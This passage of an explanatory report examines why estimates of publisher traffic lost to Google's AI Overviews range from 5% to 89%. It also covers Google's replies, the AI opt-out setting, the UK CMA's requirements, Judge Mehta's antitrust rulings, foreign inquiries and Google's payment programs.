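The search analytics company Authoritas, which supplied DMG Media's data, found a smaller effect across UK publishers that summer. Their click-through rate per search fell by almost 50% when an AI Overview appeared, according to *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds* (Brooker, 2025). The 89% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a typical publisher lost, even on searches that showed an AI Overview.

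A lower click-through rate doesn't always mean fewer clicks. *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), a study of 53 brands by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found that the rate for brands cited in AI Overviews fell from 2.52% to 1.21% in October 2025. Their clicks hardly changed, at about 400,000 a month, but their impressions doubled. In November, their clicks fell by about a quarter.

### About 5% fewer search visits to Wikipedia

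The lowest estimate comes from *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, the University of Washington study that compared Wikipedia articles across languages. Each comparison used about half a million articles. After AI Overviews launched in the United States, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones. The researchers estimated an average loss of about 100 million visits a month.

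The estimate covers all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from other search engines, from countries without AI Overviews and from Google searches that didn't show one. In an invented example, 40% of search visits come from the United States, a third of the searches that lead to them show an AI Overview, and an AI Overview reduces visits from those searches by 40%. Total search visits would then fall by only about 5%. The estimate is therefore compatible with a large effect on visits from searches that show an AI Overview.

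The 5% estimate also assumes that English and other-language traffic would have kept moving in parallel without AI Overviews. When the researchers tested departures from that assumption, the result held up to 40% of the largest change seen before the launch for German, and 35% for French. A larger departure, still well within the range seen before the launch, could leave no clear effect. A third comparison, with Japanese articles over a shorter period, gave a fall of 16.53%, which supports the direction of the result but makes 5% look less precise.

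The study counts only the page on which a reader arrives from a search engine, so it misses any further articles that a lost visitor would have read. Wikipedia withholds monthly counts below 10 for each article, but the researchers filled those gaps in two opposite ways and got almost the same result.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human visits from all sources were 8% lower between March and August 2025 than a year earlier, according to Cyber Daily's *Wikipedia says AI is hurting traffic* (2025). The foundation blamed both social media and generative AI.

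### Why the figures range from 5% to 89%

| Figure | What fell | Baseline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMG Media: 89% | Click-through rate | Searches without an AI Overview | UK desktop searches with an AI Overview and a visible Daily Mail link |
| Brooker: almost 50% | Click-through rate | Searches without an AI Overview | UK publishers' searches with an AI Overview |
| Pew: 47% | Share of visits followed by a click on a result | Searches without an AI Overview | US panelists' searches with an AI Overview |
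| Chartbeat: 40% | Page views from Google Search | A year earlier | All Google searches leading to hundreds of publishers |
| Wikimedia: 8% | Human visits | A year earlier | Visits to Wikipedia from any source |
| Wikipedia study: about 5% | Visits from search engines | The same articles in German and French | All search visits to English Wikipedia |

Most of the larger figures cover only searches with an AI Overview, while the smaller ones also include visits that AI Overviews couldn't have affected. Chartbeat's figure, a 40% fall, is the exception because it covers all Google searches.

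AI Overviews alone probably can't explain a fall that large. In Agarwal and Sen's randomized experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks across all searches by about 19%, compared with showing none. Google already showed AI Overviews in July 2025, so only the growth in their effect since then could contribute to Chartbeat's figure. News publishers may be more exposed than the average website, and AI Mode spread to many more countries during that year. The rest of the fall could come from chatbots, ranking changes or a quieter month for news.

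### Google's account of total clicks

Google's main reply is still Liz Reid's August 2025 statement that the total number of clicks it sends to websites was "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. Abu-Fadel reports that Nick Fox, a senior vice president, told the BBC that "from our point of view, the web is thriving."

Google's total clicks to websites can stay stable even when publishers lose heavily. If news publishers receive five of every 100 clicks from Google and lose 40% of them, the total falls by only two clicks, and forums or video sites could easily make up the difference. Business Today's *Google denies AI Overviews are cutting website traffic* (2025) reports that Reid acknowledged in her 2025 post that some sites were losing visits while others gained, as people turned to forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand perspectives. Social Media Today objected that this is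 little comfort to the businesses losing traffic.

Reid also argued that some reports of falling traffic reflected changes from before Google introduced its AI features. The Wall Street Journal's figures, which Abu-Fadel cites, give this some support, as they show declines at several large news sites since 2022, two years before AI Overviews launched. But the argument doesn't apply to the Wikipedia study, which compared traffic before and after the launch, and it doesn't explain why the decline in Chartbeat's data has become steeper.

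Reid's statement also came near the start of the year in which Chartbeat recorded the 40% fall, so it isn't evidence of what happened to total clicks during that year.

In the November 2026 interview that Schwartz quotes, Reid talked instead about which websites people still want to visit. She said a page that only gives the time zone in Japan is "just not that useful," whereas people who used to spend an hour a week on fashion blogs still want to hear from other people. She saw less interest in "very shallow surface level reporting" and continued demand for expertise, personal experience and in-depth research.

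This account of which sites lose most is reasonable and fits the experiments' finding that AI Overviews mainly reduce clicks on searches for information. But publishers can't check it against Google's data. To support it, Google would need to show that visits to in-depth articles held up while visits to simple factual pages fell. It is also less reassuring to people who run sites of simple factual pages than the claim that "the web is thriving".

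Google has published very little that would test any of these statements. Its statements about billions of clicks are too vague to compare over time, and the click data it released in December 2026 show site owners only their own sites, so neither shows whether total clicks have risen or fallen. Google could settle much of the argument without revealing how many clicks it sends by publishing a yearly index of the total, with 2024 set at 100 and separate figures for news, forums and shops.

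### Traffic figures since October 15

Most of the traffic figures published since Google announced its new links cover an earlier period. Chartbeat's figures for North America, published on October 19, cover July to September. *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026), published on November 9, reported another large decline at Ziff Davis, a US digital publisher. The timing suggests that this figure covers the company's third quarter, which ended two weeks before Google's announcement.

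Ziff Davis also pointed to Search Console's AI report, which did not yet include clicks. The same day, Southern covered a test in which one website withdrew from AI answers. The test estimated how many clicks those answers supplied, but not how many the new links added.

None of these figures can isolate the effect of the October changes, and even later traffic totals may not show it clearly. In Agarwal and Sen's data from early 2026, about 41 of every 100 searches had an AI Overview, and users clicked links inside the overviews about three times per 100 such searches. That is 1.2 of the 52 total clicks per 100 searches overall. If Google's new design doubled clicks on those links without taking any from the ordinary results, total clicks would rise by only 2.4%. A publisher whose monthly visits from Google had fallen from 1,000 to 600 would regain about 14, an increase that would be hard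 to distinguish from the effect of a slightly busier month for news.

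## Opt-outs, lawsuits and payments sought by publishers

Besides better links, publishers want to keep their work out of AI answers without disappearing from Google's ordinary search results, and many want Google to pay when it uses that work. They have taken these demands to regulators and courts in several countries, and have so far made more progress on controlling how their work is used than on getting paid for it.

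### A setting for leaving AI answers

Until 2026, a website could leave AI Overviews only by giving something up in ordinary search. The "nosnippet" instruction, for example, keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews but also removes the short extract below its ordinary link, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. In January, Google said in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was exploring a separate control but didn't want to make Search "fragmented or confusing." In February a Google executive called such a control a huge engineering challenge, and Google began testing one less than four months later.

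Site owners can opt out of Google's AI search features through a setting in Search Console; sites are included by default. Google then stops linking to an excluded site in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, and stops using its pages to write those answers. The change usually takes a few days, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

Owners can choose different settings for different parts of a site. A newspaper could register its recipe section separately in Search Console and exclude only that. Otherwise, the section inherits the whole site's setting, according to Google's help page. Owners can't yet exclude a single article this way.

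Google says it doesn't use the opt-out as a ranking signal, so an excluded site should keep its place in ordinary results. The setting doesn't stop Google from training AI models on the site. To prevent that, the owner needs a separate instruction called Google-Extended.

The effect of opting out on news carousels is less clear. NewzDash, a company that tracks news results, found that 15.5% of the Top Stories carousels Google showed for trending US news searches were inside an AI Overview. John Shehata, who runs NewzDash, expects publishers that opt out to lose their place in those carousels, though Google had not confirmed this when Search Engine Journal reported it in August. If Shehata is right, Google's expansion of the carousels in October gave news sites more to lose by opting out.

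Google first offered the setting to some website owners in the United Kingdom on June 3. It has been available to all websites worldwide since August 31, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

### What a site gains by leaving

A site that opts out on its own doesn't get back the visits it lost to AI answers. Suppose a newspaper is the first result for a question about a pilots' strike. At the rates Agarwal and Sen found, its ordinary link gets 23 clicks per 100 searches without an AI Overview and 12 with one. A link in the overview adds one more. If the newspaper opts out, Google can still write the overview from other newspapers' reports, leaving the newspaper with only its 12 ordinary clicks. It would get 23 only if Google stopped showing an overview for that question, which would probably require most of its rivals to opt out too. But each rival has a reason to stay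 in, because it might get the link the newspaper gave up.

Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, two competition-law researchers, argued in a 2026 paper that an opt-out "would be ineffective" because it would neither protect publishers' business models nor give them a meaningful choice. Radsch also expects little from letting publishers opt out one at a time. Rahul Jain, whose company helps brands appear in AI answers, thinks opting out will hurt most publishers because it removes them from where people are looking.

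Publishers may gain more by threatening to opt out than by doing so. A large publisher, or several together, could offer to stay in AI answers in return for money. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) expects the opt-out control to strengthen publishers' position in such talks. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explicitly allow Google to negotiate with a publisher over the publisher's use of the control. A small website has little to bargain with because Google can easily replace it.

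Publishers' complaint is partly about consent. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, told the CMA that its members have to let Google crawl their sites to appear in search, and that Google takes advantage of this to use the same content in AI answers. More prominent links can't replace the right to refuse this use, but they could make publishers less likely to exercise it. If the AI Overview link brought the newspaper 11 clicks per 100 searches instead of one, the newspaper would get the same 23 visits as it would with no overview. Google offers both links and an opt-out, and reminds site owners that excluded sites get no traffic from its AI features.

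### What the CMA requires

The CMA made the opt-out a legal duty on June 3, 2026, the day Google began testing it. The binding text, CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, applies to AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. It also covers attribution, links and click data:

| Subject | What Google must do | Deadline | Google's steps by early December 2026 |
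|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Let publishers withhold content from AI answers and AI training; for AI answers, by section of a site and by page | December 3, 2026; single pages by March 3, 2027 | Opt-out setting, worldwide since August; Google-Extended for training |
| Data | Give publishers clear and detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI answers | December 3, 2026 | Impressions since June; clicks and click-through rates since December 1 |
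| Attribution | Take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately, with "a clear means to access" it | December 3, 2026 | Several link redesigns, though Google hasn't presented them as a response to the CMA |
| Retaliation | Not penalize sites in ordinary results for opting out | December 3, 2026 | States that the setting is not a ranking signal |

The CMA influenced the opt-out. On the day in January that the CMA opened its consultation, Google said it was exploring an opt-out, and it mentioned the regulator when it announced the test in June. In its reply to the consultation, Google denied that recent changes to Search had harmed publishers but accepted that the opt-out could be useful to them. Google went beyond its legal duty by offering the opt-out outside the UK.

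The CMA's one-page summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), says Google must provide "referral data so publishers can assess the quality of traffic." A newspaper could use this data to recognize visitors from AI answers in its own analytics software and see how many subscribe. The click totals Google added to Search Console on December 1 can't show that by themselves. Many publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA did not require them. Google had argued that people move between the two too freely for separate figures to be reliable.

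More prominent links are no substitute for any of this data. In fact, publishers need the data to find out whether the links work.

### Whether the October changes answer the CMA

The attribution rule is the only part of the requirement that the October changes could help satisfy. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the decision that explains the rules, reports that many publishers and other respondents asked for clearer direction, such as "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. Google wanted no attribution rule, saying that it already had good reason to credit its sources and that the proposed rule could make it show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources and lead to fewer clicks.

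The CMA kept the attribution rule but left the design to Google because it saw risks in prescribing a design. Google only has to take "reasonable steps," and it can weigh attribution against page design and user experience. A publisher therefore couldn't use this rule to demand a link in the first line of an answer.

More inline links, placed higher up, would give readers a clearer way to reach the sources. The other October changes fit the rule less well, since "Dive Deeper" articles and carousel cards are not necessarily sources for the answer.

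Neither Google nor the CMA appears to have connected the October changes to the requirement. Google announced them seven weeks before the requirement took effect, but it had been adding links since well before the CMA's decision. The changes may help Google show that it complies, even if it would have made them anyway.

How much they help will depend on what the CMA measures. The CMA says it may look at how often links appear in AI answers and how many there are, or at whether users trust the answers. A simple count would increase with extra links even if nobody clicked them, and it would not reflect the fall in link position that Peec AI reported in the autumn. But the CMA also plans to use click and referral data to check whether publishers are keeping their traffic, which would be a much better test.

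### Judge Mehta's rulings

American publishers have so far failed to get similar rules from the courts. In 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized search. As Radsch recounts, when he decided on remedies in September 2025, he did not order Google to let publishers opt out of its AI products. He wrote that the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher" and that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it."

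Mehta accepted that generative AI had brought publishers new challenges, and he didn't find that they were unharmed. Radsch argues that Agarwal and Sen have since supplied the missing evidence, although too late for that case.

Better evidence on clicks would probably not have saved the newspapers whose lawsuit Mehta dismissed on March 20, 2026. The owners of local news outlets in Arkansas and Mississippi had accused Google of monopolizing online news as well as search, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026). Most of Mehta's reasons concerned how antitrust law applied to their claims:

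- The newspapers lacked antitrust standing, the right to bring such a case, because they hadn't shown that they took part in the market Google was supposedly restraining. Their claims also came too late, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers’ ‘Monopoly Broth’ Antitrust Claims* (2026).
- They hadn't plausibly shown that Google has monopoly power in online news. Their figures counted someone watching an old music video on YouTube as a visit to a news source but left out visits through news apps, MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out News Publishers' Monopoly Claims Against Google* reports.
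- Google wasn't "tying" two products together, which means selling one only to customers who also buy the other. The newspapers said they had to supply content for AI in order to appear in search. Mehta replied that supplying something is different from buying it, Press Gazette reports. He also agreed with Google that Search and AI Overviews are not separate products.

The tying ruling is a bigger obstacle to similar lawsuits than the remark about evidence, because publishers would still be suppliers rather than buyers even if an experiment showed that AI Overviews reduce visits.

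Mehta has also dismissed antitrust claims by Chegg, an online education company, and Penske Media, whose titles include The Hollywood Reporter, as Abu-Fadel reported in October. He ruled after early May, when he declined to hear oral argument, calling it "unnecessary," according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument* (2026). Abu-Fadel doesn't give Mehta's reasons. They may differ from those in the newspapers' case, which began in 2023, before AI Overviews existed.

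Better links could reduce the losses a publisher claims in court, but they wouldn't settle whether Google may require sites to supply content for its AI answers in order to appear in search results. Google argues that Search is one product, which would mean publishers have no separate AI service to refuse. Publishers want the courts to treat search and AI answers as separate products.

### Inquiries in Europe, Turkey, Brazil and India

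The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI in December 2025. In July 2026 it asked publishers whether they planned to use the opt-out and, if not, what would persuade them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). If most say they can't realistically opt out, the Commission will have a reason to demand more from Google. Five French publishing and marketing groups announced an EU complaint against Google on October 29, three months after AI Overviews reached France. The Commission's investigation could end in binding changes or fines of up to 10% of Google's annual global revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

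The French groups object to lost traffic, which better links might reduce, but also to having no "effective control" over the use of their work. Their public statement gives no traffic figures, so it adds little evidence of lost traffic.

Turkey has gone further than the Commission. On October 8 its Competition Board ordered Google to let news publishers decide on AI use of their content without losing visibility elsewhere on Google. Google must also offer publishers terms that reflect the economic value of their content, and must not discriminate among publishers, according to Rijo (2026), *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*. The order applies while a full investigation continues. The regulator's announcement gives no deadline and doesn't explain how Google should calculate the content's value.

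Brazil's competition authority, CADE, has opened an inquiry into Google concerning payment to publishers. India's competition authority is also examining how Google's AI search affects publishers. Radsch listed both inquiries as ongoing on November 20.

### Two ways Google pays publishers

Google runs two payment programs. Abu-Fadel reports that the first is a news licensing pilot, which Google says includes about 400 publishers, among them The Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times.

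The second is a smaller test that pays publishers whose content "contributes significantly" to answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app. Google confirmed the test to Digiday, according to *Should Publishers Block Google's AI From Using Their Content?* (Wilson-Beales, 2026). Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, including some outside the news business. It shows their monthly earnings in Search Console but not how it calculates them, and one executive called the system "quite black box." Another source said the early payments were small compared with advertising revenue.

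The CMA had considered a phrase similar to "contributes significantly" for its attribution rule. Google objected that it is inherently difficult to determine which sources contribute significantly to an answer, and the CMA dropped the idea. Google now seems to have a method that is good enough for payments, where errors in individual answers could average out over a month. The method may still be too rough to decide which sources to credit in each answer, but regulators that want Google to pay for content could reasonably ask how it works.

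No UK regulator has required Google to pay publishers. The law firm Steptoe says in *The Tiger Awakes* that this limits the practical impact of the CMA's rules. The CMA has said it will work on further measures "if needed" to ensure a fair exchange of value. In France, the newspaper association Apig wants the competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, according to Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026).

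Links can partly replace payment, because visits earn publishers money. Suppose a website loses 1,000 visits a month to AI answers, each worth five cents in advertising, and gets 100 back through the links in those answers. Its net loss is $45 a month, and doubling the clicks with better links would only reduce that to $40. Unlike a payment from Google, a visit may also lead to a subscription, so some publishers might prefer visits if they got enough of them.

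Google says publicly that its AI features already help publishers strengthen their audiences, which suggests that it sees visits as a return for their content. Radsch objects that platforms and policymakers keep treating attribution as the answer, even though links inside AI Overviews bring few clicks. Publishers are also wary of the money on offer. One executive warned that accepting it could weaken a publisher in later negotiations, because Google could say that it had already paid.
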